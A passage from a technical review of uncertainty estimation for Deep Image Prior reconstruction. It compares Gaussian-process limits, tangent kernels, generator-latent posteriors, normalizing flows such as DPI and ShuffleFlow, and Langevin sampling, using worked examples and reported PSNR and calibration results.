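Applying the formula repeatedly gives the correlation for deeper networks. For the convergence, Cheng and colleagues rely on *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which proves that random networks with many layers also approach a GP as the layers widen. They sampled one-dimensional networks with 256 filters and found that the correlations agreed well with the formula, though less closely at large offsets.

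### How far the correlations reach

In the formula, the output correlation at an offset depends only on the input correlation at that offset. The patches of neighbouring outputs overlap, but this adds no correlation because a shared input pixel is multiplied by a different, independent weight in each patch.

| Correlation in the input | After one ReLU layer | After two | After four |
|---|---|---|---|
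| 0 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

In white noise, any two different pixels have correlation 0. After four layers, every pair has correlation 0.68, whether the pixels are neighbours or in opposite corners. An image from this prior is one random grey level plus independent speckle, and the posterior mean would fill a hole with a single flat value. The usual DIP input, uniform noise between 0 and 0.1, has a positive mean, which raises all the starting correlations equally but does not make them depend on distance.

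Blurring the input noise is one way to make the correlations between pixels depend on the network's depth. Nearby pixels then start out strongly correlated and distant ones weakly correlated. Each further layer raises the weak correlations most, so correlations extend over longer distances in a deeper network.

Upsampling, the step in which an hourglass network enlarges its arrays, correlates neighbouring pixels even when the input is white noise, because those pixels come from the same coarse value. Cheng and colleagues measured long-range correlations in such networks and suggest that they help to explain why upsampling matters in a DIP. Radhakrishnan, Stefanakis and colleagues (2021), in *Simple, Fast, and Flexible Framework for Matrix Completion*, found a similar effect in the neural tangent kernel, the matrix K that governs gradient descent. Each extra level of downsampling and upsampling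 doubles the width of the region used to fill in a missing pixel. A hole m pixels wide and high needs at least log₂(m + 1) levels, rounded down, so a hole 63 pixels across needs at least six. With fewer levels, some pixels receive an average of the whole image.

But upsampling usually violates the theorem's stationarity condition. If a layer doubles the width of a row by repeating each value, pixels 1 and 2 are identical, while pixels 2 and 3 come from different values, although both pairs are one pixel apart. Cheng and colleagues note that only special band-limited filters avoid this. The hourglass networks used in practice are therefore only approximately stationary.

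### The posterior for two pixels

In the two-pixel image, pixel 1 has a measured value of 0.8 and pixel 2 is missing. Suppose that each pixel has prior mean 0 and variance 1, that their correlation is 0.9, and that the measurement noise has variance 0.01. The GP formulas in *Regression* then give, for pixel 2,

mean = 0.9 × 0.8 / (1 + 0.01) = 0.713

variance = 1 − 0.9² / (1 + 0.01) = 0.198

Gradient descent from an all-zero image with a coupling of 0.9 would end at 0.72, nearly the same estimate but without a variance. For the measured pixel, the posterior mean is 0.792 and the variance is 0.0099.

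The posterior standard deviation of pixel 2 is 0.445, so its 90% interval runs from −0.02 to 1.44. That is wider than the brightness range from 0 to 1, because a prior variance of 1 is far too large for such an image. Dividing both the prior variance and the noise variance by 25 leaves the mean at 0.713 but narrows the interval to between 0.57 and 0.86.

The mean depends on the ratio of the two variances, while the width also depends on their absolute size, so a good reconstruction doesn't show that the error bars have the right size. In the GP limit, the variance of the random weights sets the prior variance. Arridge and colleagues report that most DIP studies use standard deep-learning initialisation schemes. These schemes were not designed to match the contrast of a particular image.

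### A fitted network compared with the exact GP

Cheng and colleagues compared the DIP with its limiting GP on an inpainting task with a 64 by 64 image. The DIP was a U-Net, an hourglass network with links between its two halves, and had two levels of downsampling and upsampling. They varied the number of channels per layer from 16 to 512 and computed the GP's posterior exactly. As the number of channels grew, the DIP's PSNR approached that of the GP, and they judged 256 channels enough for a network of this size. The GP also reconstructed the image better with the limiting kernel than with a standard Gaussian-shaped kernel whose width they had fitted to the observed pixels. They attribute this to the limiting kernel's heavier tails, which let distant pixels contribute.

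Their project page states that the DIP fit matches the GP posterior mean as the number of channels increases. The evidence is a match in PSNR on one small image, but two different reconstructions can have the same PSNR. The comparison also does not test the GP's variance.

The exact GP requires too much memory and computation for images of ordinary size. It uses a covariance for every pair of pixels, so memory grows with the square of the number of pixels and computing time with the cube. For the 64 by 64 image, the covariance matrix has 17 million entries and takes up 67 megabytes. A 500 by 500 image needs 233 GB and more than 200,000 times as much computation.

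Radhakrishnan and colleagues later removed most of the memory needed for the tangent kernel. For a network with three levels, they compute the kernel of a 16 by 16 image in about 11 seconds and expand it exactly to 512 by 512. This takes less than 100 MB, compared with roughly 256 GB for the full matrix. The method works for random inputs and nearest-neighbour upsampling, where the kernel repeats in a regular pattern.

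### Error bars that ignore the picture

The variance calculation for pixel 2 uses the prior variance, the correlation and the noise variance, but not the value of 0.8 measured at pixel 1. If that value had been 0.1, the mean for pixel 2 would have been 0.089 and the variance still 0.198. The variance is independent of the measured values in any GP with a fixed kernel and Gaussian noise. *Regression* states that it "does not depend on the observed targets, but only on the inputs", which here are the positions of the observed pixels.

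This is a severe limitation for image restoration. If two holes have the same shape, are far from the image border and have all their surrounding pixels observed, a stationary GP gives them identical error bars. It does so even when one is in a clear sky and the other crosses the edge of a roof, although the sky is much easier to fill in. In denoising, where every pixel is observed, the uncertainty map is the same everywhere except near the border, so it is nearly useless for finding the less reliable parts of a reconstruction.

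Choosing the kernel's length scale and variance to suit the image lets the measured values affect the error bars. But these settings apply to the whole image, so they cannot make the error bars narrower in the sky than at the roof. With the kernel fixed in advance, the predictive variance does not depend on the measured values, so a user can compute it before taking any data and use it to decide which pixels or projection angles to measure.

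Cheng and colleagues also publish uncertainty maps obtained by Langevin sampling of the weights of an ordinary network. Variance is low in missing regions with uniform surroundings, such as walls and sky, and higher near the boundaries of objects. A GP with a fixed stationary kernel could not make variance depend on image content in this way. The maps alone do not show whether the sampler is accurate. If it is, the finite network's posterior is far from its GP limit in the property a user needs; otherwise, the pattern may come from the sampling method.

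### Does gradient descent reach the Bayesian posterior?

Cheng and colleagues left open whether the posterior of deeper networks also matches the GP posterior. A year later, Hron and colleagues showed that under exact Bayesian inference the posterior converges to the GP posterior at any depth for which the prior over outputs converges to a GP, provided the likelihood is continuous and bounded. The Gaussian likelihood of a DIP meets this condition. The result follows because Bayes' rule reweights the prior by the likelihood, which depends on the weights only through the network's outputs. In their numerical test, fully connected networks with three hidden layers came to agree with the GP posterior as the width rose from 1 to 1,000.

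The theorem assumes that the number of measurements stays fixed while the width grows. A DIP with 128 channels and tens of thousands of measured pixels is far from this limit. For networks with one hidden layer whose width is comparable to the number of data points, *A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks* (2022) derives a multivariate Student's t-distribution in place of the Gaussian. Its error bars do depend on the measured values, but only through one factor that scales them all equally. Nobody has shown that the result extends to a DIP.

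Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) showed in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that when gradient descent fits very wide networks from random starts, their outputs also follow a Gaussian distribution. In general, this distribution is not the posterior of any probabilistic model, so an ensemble's spread can't generally be read as posterior uncertainty. This is because the covariance C, which describes how pixels vary together when the weights are random, generally differs from the tangent kernel K, which describes how gradient descent spreads a correction from one pixel to another. A DIP fits all its layers. If only the last layer were fitted, the two matrices would coincide in the wide limit, and a fit run to convergence from a random start would be a valid draw from the posterior given noise-free data.

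The two matrices can differ greatly. For a plain convolutional network on white noise, the correlation in C rises towards 1 as layers are added. Tachella, Tang and Davies (2020), in *The Neural Tangent Link Between CNN Denoisers and Non-Local Filters*, calculated that in K the value for two different pixels is about a quarter of the value for a pixel with itself. In the two-pixel example without noise, the Bayesian mean for the missing pixel would be close to 0.8, while gradient descent would give 0.2 on average over random starts.

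### Adam changes the kernel

Tachella and colleagues also tested whether a fixed tangent kernel can explain how well a DIP removes noise. They denoised nine colour images containing noise of standard deviation 25, using either plain gradient descent or Adam, and kept the best output of each run. The network's input was either random noise, as in a standard DIP, or the noisy image itself.

| Input | Optimiser | PSNR, U-Net | PSNR, autoencoder |
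|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Gradient descent | 16.5 | 15.0 |
| Random noise | Adam | 28.3 | 29.2 |
| Noisy image | Gradient descent | 27.1 | 26.8 |
| Noisy image | Adam | 28.1 | 29.3 |

With random input, plain gradient descent gives a worse result than the noisy image itself, which has a PSNR of about 20.2 dB. This failure is expected from the fixed kernel, which for an hourglass network on random input is only a crude blurring filter. With Adam, the kernel changes during the fit and captures similarities between different parts of the target image. This effect persists in wider networks. As channels are added, the total change in the weights shrinks under gradient descent, but under Adam it does not, and the PSNR keeps improving.

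These results are hard to reconcile with those of Cheng and colleagues, who report 28.08 dB on nine colour images at the same noise level for a method they call stochastic gradient descent. The optimiser may explain the discrepancy, because Radhakrishnan and colleagues describe the Langevin version of that method as Adam with Langevin dynamics. If the 64 by 64 comparison also used Adam, then neither the Bayesian theorem nor the tangent-kernel theory explains the agreement with the GP.

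The fixed kernel does better at inpainting. On nine photographs with large holes, Radhakrishnan and colleagues obtained an average of 29.36 dB with the tangent kernel and 28.99 dB with networks of the same architecture fitted with Adam, though the networks scored higher on four of the nine. A likely reason is that the observed pixels are free of noise, so smooth interpolation from the edge of a hole can fill much of it well, whereas a denoiser has to separate fine detail from noise throughout the image.

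Later reviews have not closed the gap. Alkhouri and colleagues point out that the tangent kernel's structure is hard to determine analytically beyond two layers. On their walnut scan, Arridge and colleagues find that the kernel's leading patterns look more like the walnut when the input is a rough reconstruction instead of random noise. Such a kernel could give different error bars at an edge and in a plain region, even if it stayed fixed throughout the fit. But this kernel depends on the measurement, so it is no longer a prior in the strict sense. Combining it with a likelihood for the same measurement counts the data twice, which can make the error bars too narrow.

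## What changes when the latent input is inferred instead of fixed?

A DIP fixes the latent input z and fits the weights. Restoration with a trained generative model does the reverse. For any generator g with constant weights, Bayes' rule gives the posterior over its inputs:

p(z | y) ∝ p(y | g(z)) p(z)

Here p(z) is the distribution of inputs before the measurement. Drawing z from this posterior and passing each draw through g gives a predictive distribution of images. Every image comes from g, so the result depends heavily on how g got its weights.

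### Untrained weights

Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Deep Random Projector*, optimise the input of an untrained network in order to make the DIP faster. They freeze the random weights, apart from a few scale and shift parameters in the normalisation layers, and use a shallower network. They then adjust z to minimise

‖y − A g(z)‖ + λ TV(g(z))

where TV is total variation. On two sets of noisy photographs, at two noise levels each, the method reached its best image in 11 to 22 times less time than a DIP, and the PSNR of that image was 0.5 to 0.8 dB higher.

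Much of this quality comes from the total variation penalty. Without it, the PSNR falls from 28.82 to 23.93 dB under light Gaussian noise and from 25.32 to 15.31 dB under heavy impulse noise. Li, Wang and colleagues suspect that optimising the input of a frozen random network suppresses the network's own bias towards natural images. The method also overfits, as a DIP does, and needs a stopping rule. Cheng and colleagues had already found that optimising the input did not help in their DIP experiments. This is probably because a DIP's weights can already fit almost any image.

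Optimising z gives no uncertainty. Like MAP estimation of the weights, it ends at a single point and therefore a single image.

With a frozen random network, sampling z instead of optimising it would give a proper posterior. But the prior would consist of the images that network makes from random inputs, which look more like filtered noise than photographs. Adding a total variation penalty would improve this prior, though the spread of the samples would then depend heavily on the penalty and its weight λ.

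A frozen random network can come close to almost any image if z is large enough, and the input of a standard DIP holds 32 numbers for every pixel. A trained generator can produce a narrower range of images. When Li, Wang and colleagues filled in face photographs with 10% of the pixels missing, their method reached 42 dB after 100 seconds, while a generator pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, reached 25 dB. The researchers suggest that the faces differed too much from the generator's training images. This restriction hurts the fit here, but it also makes a trained generator informative as a prior.

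### The latents of a trained generator

Böhm, Lanusse and Seljak (2019), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Generative Models*, infer the latents of a variational autoencoder trained on clean handwritten digits. The latent input has only ten numbers. For an image with missing pixels and Gaussian noise, the log posterior is

log p(z | y) = − Σᵢ (g(z)ᵢ − yᵢ)² / 2σ² − Σⱼ zⱼ² / 2 + constant

The first sum runs over the observed pixels and the second over the ten latents, which have a standard normal prior. The latents of a VAE's training images don't follow that prior exactly, so Böhm and colleagues add a second network that reshapes them to match. They train once, and the same generator works for masks, noise and blur because only the likelihood changes.

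They approximate the posterior as follows.

1. Start from about ten random latents and descend from each to a nearby peak of the posterior, which takes about ten seconds per start.
2. Discard duplicates and any point that is not a true peak.
3. Fit a Gaussian around each peak, with a width taken from the curvature there.
4. Weight each Gaussian by its share of the posterior probability, which depends on both the height and the width of the peak.
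5. Draw latents from this mixture and pass them through the generator.

In one test, Böhm and colleagues masked a handwritten 4 so that the visible part could also belong to a 9. The posterior had two main peaks, with 25% and 75% of the probability, and the samples included both digits. A map of standard deviations would describe this posterior badly, because a pixel that is white in one digit and black in the other would have a standard deviation of 0.43, and a value near its mean would be wrong for both digits. Böhm and colleagues therefore present samples instead of a variance map, but they do not test how often the posterior contains the truth.

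Variational inference is the more common way to approximate such a posterior. One chooses a simple family of distributions q(z), usually Gaussians, and adjusts q to bring it close to p(z | y). The starting point is the identity

log p(y) = E[ log p(y | g(z)) + log p(z) − log q(z) ] + KL( q(z) ‖ p(z | y) )

where the expectation is over z drawn from q. The KL divergence is never negative, so the expectation is a lower bound on log p(y), known as the evidence lower bound (ELBO). The left side does not depend on q, so raising the bound must reduce the divergence from the posterior. All the terms inside the expectation are computable, although the posterior itself is not.

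*Bayesian Image Reconstruction using Deep Generative Models* (Marinescu, Moyer and Golland, 2020) applies this to StyleGAN2, which generates realistic images of up to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The latent input here has 18 vectors of 512 numbers, one vector for each layer. The method gives each number a Gaussian and fits the means and standard deviations to a single damaged image. When that image is a face reduced to 4 by 4 pixels, sampling from the fitted Gaussians produces varied, plausible faces.

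The width of this posterior is partly a design choice. Marinescu and colleagues found the samples too similar, so they added a prior that favours larger standard deviations in q, which means the optimum is no longer the Gaussian closest to the posterior. They report that the method still overfits in harder cases. They also tried SGLD, which diverged, and a variational form of the Adam optimiser, which gave samples with little variety. Böhm and colleagues had trouble with variational inference even with ten latents, because the peaks of the fitted Gaussians missed the true peak of the posterior. So even with a good generator, the approximation can make a latent posterior wrong.

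Both methods need training data, whereas a DIP needs none. The VAE needs clean images of digits. Marinescu and colleagues trained on tens of thousands of faces, about 240,000 chest X-rays and 7,329 brain scans, and training a generator took almost two weeks on four graphics processors. Such training is feasible for faces, but often not for the scientific and medical images for which people choose a DIP.

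### Images the generator cannot make

A latent posterior describes uncertainty only over the images the generator can make. If the true image is not one of them, more data can make the posterior narrower without bringing it closer to that image.

Suppose the generator for the two-pixel image was trained on images whose two pixels are always equal, so that g(z) = (0.5 + 0.2z, 0.5 + 0.2z), with a standard normal z. Pixel 1 is measured as 0.8, with noise of standard deviation 0.02, and pixel 2 is missing. The posterior for z then has mean 1.485 and standard deviation 0.0995. This gives both pixels a mean of 0.797 and a standard deviation of 0.020, so the missing pixel appears as certain as the measured one. If an edge runs between the pixels and the true value of pixel 2 is 0.6, the estimate is off by about ten standard deviations.

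Böhm and colleagues address this with a model-error term. They write the measurement as

y = A [ g(z) + n_model ] + n

where n_model is Gaussian noise that stands for the difference between the generator's best attempt and the true image. They estimate its size by passing images through the VAE and measuring how far the outputs are from the originals. In the example, a model error with standard deviation 0.1 at each pixel has the following effect.

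| Treatment of model error | Mean for pixel 2 | Standard deviation | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.797 | 0.020 | 0.764 to 0.830 |
| In the likelihood only | 0.738 | 0.091 | 0.589 to 0.888 |
| In the likelihood and in the samples | 0.738 | 0.135 | 0.516 to 0.960 |

The term acts in two places. In the likelihood, it stops the fit from following the measured pixels too closely, which widens the posterior for z. The true image also differs from g(z) by n_model, so an accurate interval has to include that variance as well as the spread of the samples. The samples that Böhm and colleagues display are plain generator outputs, as in the second row, so they understate the uncertainty about the true image.

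The likelihood variance should be σ_model² + σ_data², because the two errors at an observed pixel are independent and additive in the paper's model. The paper's printed formula adds the inverse variances instead. In the example, that would give a variance of 0.00038, which is smaller than the noise variance of 0.0004 alone, so accounting for the generator's error would make the posterior narrower.

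Even a correct model-error term describes the average error on images like those in the training set. An unusual image, such as a scan with a rare tumour, may be much further from anything the generator can make, but the same term applies to it. Marinescu and colleagues report such failures. Some of their reconstructions don't match the input when reduced to its resolution, which the team attributes to the generator's limited ability to produce unseen images. Comparing the reconstruction with the input reveals this mismatch, but would not reveal an error confined to missing pixels.

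### Why random inputs collapse to one image

Without clean training images, the generator has to learn its weights from damaged measurements. Feeding a DIP a new random z at every step and minimising the average data error doesn't ensure that each z gives a different plausible image. As with noise added to the input, the fit removes any spread in the observed pixels and leaves the spread in the missing ones uncontrolled. Adding a penalty R(x) for implausible images doesn't help, since every z then produces the same image, the one with the lowest total loss.

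The remedy comes from asking for a distribution close to the posterior, instead of images that each have a low loss. Let q(x) be the distribution of the generator's outputs. Its KL divergence from the posterior is

KL( q(x) ‖ p(x | y) ) = E[ log q(x) − log p(x | y) ]

Bayes' rule replaces log p(x | y) with log p(y | x) + log p(x) − log p(y), which gives

KL = E[ − log p(y | x) − log p(x) ] + E[ log q(x) ] + log p(y)

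The first expectation is the usual data error plus penalty, averaged over the outputs, and the last term is constant. The obvious approach omits the middle term, E[log q(x)], which is the negative entropy of the outputs. This term falls as the outputs spread out and grows without limit as they shrink towards a single image.

The one-pixel posterior from earlier, with mean 0.66 and variance v = 0.008, shows the balance. Let the generator be x = m + s z, with z standard normal. Up to constants, the KL divergence is

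(m − 0.66)² / 2v + s² / 2v − log s

Without the last (entropy) term, the minimum is at s = 0, and every z gives 0.66. With it, the minimum is at s² = v, the posterior variance. Multiplying the entropy term by a weight β moves the minimum to s² = βv, so a weight of 4 doubles the error bar and a weight of 0 removes it.

### An invertible flow fitted to one measurement

The difficulty is computing log q(x), because an ordinary network gives no formula for the density of its outputs. Sun and Bouman, in *Deep Probabilistic Imaging* (DPI), use a normalizing flow, a network built so that every output comes from exactly one input. The density then follows from how much the network stretches space around z:

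log q(x) = log π(z) − log | det(dG/dz) |

Here G is the flow, π is the standard normal density, and the determinant of the matrix of derivatives measures the stretching. For a general network, this determinant would take a great deal of computation. A flow avoids this by using coupling layers. Each layer splits its vector in two, leaves one half unchanged, and scales and shifts the other half by amounts that a small network computes from the unchanged half. The layer's determinant is then the product of the scales. Shuffling the vector between layers lets every element change.

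Sun and Bouman start with an untrained flow and fit it to one measurement by minimising, over random draws of z,

data error + λ R(G(z)) − β log | det(dG/dz) |

Once the flow is fitted, generating another sample from a new z takes little computation. Like a DIP, DPI needs no training images, but it does need an explicit prior R, such as total variation or a Gaussian with a chosen covariance. A DIP's prior comes from convolutions and early stopping, and the flow has neither in the same form. DPI therefore gives an approximate posterior under R rather than a measure of a DIP's uncertainty, and Sun and Bouman note that this posterior is sensitive to the choice of R.

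Their best evidence comes from simulated radio telescope data for a 32 by 32 image of a black hole, with a Gaussian prior so that the exact posterior has a formula. The flow's mean, standard deviations and covariances closely matched those of the exact posterior, and the match was best at β = 1, as the derivation predicts. When they added a layer that allows only non-negative brightness, the standard deviation fell in the dark centre of the image. The measurement was the same in both cases, so this drop came entirely from the added constraint.

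Atmospheric errors can make the telescope data much more ambiguous. When the fit used data products that cancel these errors, two quite different images matched the data well, one of them roughly the other rotated by 180 degrees. A single fitted flow produced both images, whereas one run of an ordinary optimiser finds only one and would give the user no sign that the other exists.

The test on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) is weaker. Sun and Bouman reconstructed one 64 by 64 pixel knee image from between 1/3.5 and 1/8.4 of the usual data. Between 98.2% and 98.7% of the pixels were within four stated standard deviations of the truth. If the errors were Gaussian, the share should be 99.99%, and the observed shares would mean the errors were 1.6 to 1.7 times as large as stated. But Sun and Bouman point out that the posterior need not be Gaussian. Any distribution has at least 93.75% of its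 probability within four standard deviations of its mean, so the result neither establishes nor rules out good calibration.

They also suggest raising β when the uncertainty looks smaller than expected. This can correct an inaccurate noise model or prior, but it makes the width of the error bars depend on what the user expected.

### One generator for many measurements

If a user has many damaged images of similar objects, the generator can learn what they have in common. Leong, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Structure From Corruption for Unsupervised Image Reconstruction*, fit a single generator to N measurements of N different images. Each measurement has its own Gaussian distribution over 40 latents, with a mean and a full covariance. They adjust the generator and all N Gaussians together to maximise the average of

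E[ log p(yᵢ | G(z)) + log p(z) − log qᵢ(z) ]

where yᵢ is the i-th measurement and z comes from its Gaussian qᵢ. To reconstruct image i, they draw latents from qᵢ and average the resulting images. The standard deviation of those images is the uncertainty map.

This is the same evidence lower bound as before, but the generator's weights are now free. It contains the entropy of the latents rather than the images, so the generator need not be invertible. Leong and colleagues call the expression a proxy and prove that it equals the bound for the images if no two latents give the same image. The two are equal in that case because the generator's stretching factor appears in both the prior and the approximate posterior over images, and cancels.

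Because of this cancellation, the latent entropy alone would not prevent collapse. With only one measurement, the optimal generator would ignore z, as in a VAE trained on a single image. The variety of the measurements prevents collapse, since no single image can fit 95 different photographs.

In principle, a very flexible generator could still overfit in another way, by reserving a small region of latent space for each measurement and reproducing its noise there. With 150 noisy digits, the penalty in the bound would be only about log 150, or 5, per image, while the gain from copying the noise in a 28 by 28 image would be about 392, half the number of pixels. The generator's limited size has to prevent this, and in their tests it apparently did, since they report no overfitting and no need for early stopping.

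They compared the method with a DIP, with total variation, and with AmbientGAN, which also learns a generator from damaged measurements. The DIP and total variation each had two settings, and the table gives the better result for each.

| Images | N | Shared generator | DIP | Total variation | AmbientGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy photographs of celebrity A | 95 | 27.0 | 25.6 | 26.9 | 22.9 |
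| Noisy photographs of celebrity B | 95 | 26.2 | 25.2 | 26.4 | 19.7 |
| Noisy handwritten 8s | 150 | 21.1 | 18.8 | 18.2 | 18.0 |
| Simulated black hole video | 60 | 29.3 | 29.0 | 25.9 | 25.7 |

The values are mean PSNRs in decibels. The shared generator clearly beats every baseline only on the digits. On the black hole video, it is 3.4 dB ahead of total variation but only 0.3 dB ahead of the DIP. On the faces, it is about as good as total variation, though slightly worse on the second set. Its advantages there are therefore mostly that it gives a distribution and needs no change of settings.

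The digit reconstructions and their uncertainty maps became more like those of a generator trained on 6,000 clean 8s as the number of measurements rose from 5 to 150. The errors were "largely within 3 standard deviations", but Leong and colleagues don't report the share of pixels within that range or a calibration score.

The quality of the bound also matters because the method uses it to choose the generator that best fits the data. Gao, Leong and colleagues (2023) tested this selection in *Image Reconstruction Without Explicit Priors*, an earlier and shorter account of the method, with ten generators, each trained on clean images of one digit. In every case tested, the bound was highest for the generator of the correct digit. For a noisy 4, the generator for 9s came close, which is reasonable because the two digits can look alike.

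Sharing a generator also lets errors spread between images. When Leong and colleagues mixed photographs with noise of standard deviation 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, the reconstructions of the noisiest ones were biased and did not match the true images well. They suggest that the cleaner measurements have more influence on the generator. The problem largely disappeared with noise levels of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Sharing can also improve reconstructions. In phase retrieval, where the data contain only the magnitudes of an image's frequency components, the PSNR was 13.6 dB with 150 measurements. Replacing half of these with an easier kind of measurement, taken of other digits, raised the PSNR to 19.4 dB for the remaining phase-retrieval half.

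Leong and colleagues' theorem for linear generators suggests a limit on recovering missing data. If the same forward operator A produced every measurement, the optimum determines only the product AG, which leaves the part of G in the null space of A undetermined. For example, if every photograph lacks the same pixel, no number of photographs will reveal what belongs there, and the architecture and starting weights will fill it in, as in a DIP. If each photograph lacks a different pixel, the others can supply the pattern. Leong and colleagues use this variation to reconstruct a simulated video of the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, where the working telescopes change from frame to frame.

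The method needs no clean images, but unlike the DIP, it can't work from a single measurement. A hospital with many similar scans could use it, but it wouldn't work for a single unusual object.

### Larger images in 2026

A flow's latent input must have as many numbers as the image has pixels, and the number of weights grows roughly with the square of the number of pixels. Going from 32 by 32 to 256 by 256 pixels multiplies the pixels by 64 and the weights by about 4,096.

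*ShuffleFlow* (Li, Starkenburg and colleagues, 2026) avoids this growth by splitting the image. It takes every eighth pixel in each direction, starting from each of the 64 possible positions, so a 256 by 256 image becomes 64 coarse versions of the whole picture, each 32 by 32 pixels. One flow generates all 64 from the same z. A second small network supplies the flow with the starting position for each one, and *ShuffleFlow* then interleaves the results into a full image. It fits both networks to a single measurement with the same three terms as DPI.

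Sharing z keeps neighbouring pixels consistent, but it weakens the derivation. The whole image now depends on 1,024 random numbers, so the samples lie on a surface of at most 1,024 dimensions in the space of 65,536 pixel values. The density q(x) in the KL divergence does not exist in that space. ShuffleFlow instead adds up the stretching factors of the 64 small images, so minimising the result is not exactly the same as minimising the divergence from the posterior. In a test with a known Gaussian posterior, the means and standard deviations still matched the true values well.

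The main experiments used a diffusion model as the prior. This is a network trained to remove noise that has been added to clean images, so it learns the direction in which a noisy image becomes more plausible. The experiments compared ShuffleFlow with earlier variational methods, including DPI, and with five diffusion samplers (Score-ALD, DPS, RED-Diff, DAPS and PnP-DM), which refine an image in many steps using both the prior and the measurement. All the methods used the same prior. The results for MRI with about a quarter of the data were as follows.

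| Method | PSNR | Log-likelihood | Pixels more than 3 standard deviations from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPI, reduced to fit in memory | 33.51 | 2.42 | 0.59% |
| ShuffleFlow | 34.56 | 2.52 | 2.44% |
| Score-ALD | 35.62 | 2.83 | 0.48% |
| DPS | 34.76 | 2.76 | 0.88% |
| RED-Diff | 33.75 | 2.04 | 9.79% |
| DAPS | 34.96 | 2.71 | 1.10% |
| PnP-DM | 35.87 | 2.86 | 1.11% |

If the errors were Gaussian, 0.27% of pixels would fall outside three standard deviations. ShuffleFlow produces better images than DPI and has a higher log-likelihood, but four times as many pixels fall outside that range. Li, Starkenburg and colleagues describe ShuffleFlow as the best variational method for both calibration and image quality, but the calibration error they report is lower for DPI in both MRI and motion deblurring. Every diffusion sampler except RED-Diff does better than ShuffleFlow on all three measures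 in the table.

On phase retrieval, the approach's error bars are far too narrow. An image and its 180-degree rotation fit the data equally well, and ShuffleFlow finds both. But around the upright image, 75.5% of the pixels were more than three standard deviations from the truth, compared with 0.5% or less for each of the five diffusion samplers. Raising the entropy weight should widen the error bars, but it caused the flow to lose one of the two solutions.

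In return, ShuffleFlow is faster when a user needs many samples. On the phase retrieval problem, it took 16 minutes to fit and produce 10,000 samples. DPS and DAPS produced 512 in about the same time and needed 20 times as long for 10,000. A few hundred samples are enough to estimate a standard deviation, so the speed matters mainly for estimating finer features, such as the shape of a two-peaked distribution.

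The diffusion priors in these tests required 12,902 clean animal photographs and 20,443 clean knee scans. ShuffleFlow can instead use total variation, which needs no training images but is a hand-written prior, as in DPI.

### A diffusion posterior in one step

*U-DAVI* moves almost all of the computation to training. Its generator takes a measurement and random noise and returns one sample from an approximate posterior in a single pass, so a new photograph needs no fitting. The loss is the usual sum of data error and the KL divergence between the generator's outputs and the prior, which is again a pretrained diffusion model.

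That divergence includes the entropy of the outputs, which has no formula because the generator is not invertible, but the method needs only the gradient. During training, a second network learns the direction in which the generator's own outputs become more probable. The method updates the generator by comparing this direction with the one in which the outputs become more probable under the prior. It adds noise to the images before the comparison because the two distributions might otherwise not overlap.

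The training set contains 49,000 clean faces. For blurred faces, *U-DAVI* reaches a PSNR of 25.61 dB in one network evaluation. DPS reaches 21.88 dB with 1,000 evaluations, while DDRM, another diffusion method, reaches 26.26 dB with 20. *U-DAVI* does best on the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of a set of reconstructions with those of real images; lower is better. It scores 28.97 on the blurred faces, against 56.82 for DDRM.

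These figures do not test the posterior. The Fréchet distance can be low if every reconstruction looks realistic, even when all the samples for one measurement are nearly identical and wrong. The published results include no coverage, calibration error or log-likelihood, so it is unknown whether the entropy term gives the samples the right spread. The generator also works only for the type of damage it was trained on, whereas a DIP user can change the forward operator and rerun the fit.

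## Can the posterior over the weights be sampled or approximated?

A user with one measurement and no clean training images can't train a generator, but can still treat the weights of a DIP as uncertain. Suppose the noise has variance s² and every weight has an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance v. Bayes' rule then gives

log p(θ | y) = −‖A f(z; θ) − y‖² / 2s² − ‖θ‖² / 2v + constant

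The uncertainty is the spread of the images f(z; θ) over this posterior. The formula is easy to evaluate for one set of weights, but averaging over all possible sets can't be done exactly when the network has millions of weights. The Gaussian process solution holds only for very wide networks. The available approximations add noise to gradient descent, switch off random parts of the network, or fit a simple distribution to the posterior.

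### Langevin dynamics

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) turns gradient descent into a sampler. Cheng and colleagues change the weights at each step by

Δθ = (ε/2) ∇ log p(θ | y) + η, with η drawn from N(0, ε)

where ε is the step size. The gradient pulls the weights towards a peak of the posterior, and the noise η pushes them away again. After a "burn-in" phase the two should balance, and the user averages the images from the later steps and takes their variance as the uncertainty.

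For a single weight whose posterior is Gaussian with variance V, this update settles at a variance of V / (1 − ε/(4V)), where ε is the step size. This is close to V when ε is very small, but a third too large when ε = V. In theory, shrinking the steps over time removes the error. The sum of the steps must be infinite, so that the weights can travel any distance, and the sum of their squares must be finite. Steps proportional to 1/t, where t is the iteration number, meet both conditions.

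The noise must also match the scale of the loss. Many programs minimise the mean squared error over N pixels with a learning rate γ. To match the formula above, the noise must then have variance 4s²γ/N, which is about 6 × 10⁻⁹ for a 256 by 256 image with s = 0.1 and γ = 0.01. Noise with T times this variance samples from a distribution proportional to p(θ | y) raised to the power 1/T, where T is called the temperature. At T = 1 the sampler targets the true posterior, a higher T makes the distribution too wide, and a T near zero shrinks it nearly to a point.

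### Results on photographs

Cheng and colleagues compared SGLD with four versions of gradient descent on nine noisy colour photographs and eleven grey ones with half the pixels missing. They ran SGLD for a fixed number of steps (20,000 for denoising, 30,000 for inpainting), but stopped the gradient descent runs close to their best iteration, which can't be identified without the true image.

| Method | PSNR, denoising | PSNR, inpainting |
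|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 28.08 | 31.23 |
| With averaging over iterations | 29.10 | 31.34 |
| With noise added to the input | 28.81 | 33.21 |
| With both | 30.33 | 33.77 |
| SGLD | 30.81 | 34.51 |

SGLD beat the best baseline on every photograph in the denoising test, without using the true image to decide when to stop. CBM3D, a denoiser that needs no training, did better than SGLD on eight of the nine photographs and averaged 31.68 dB.

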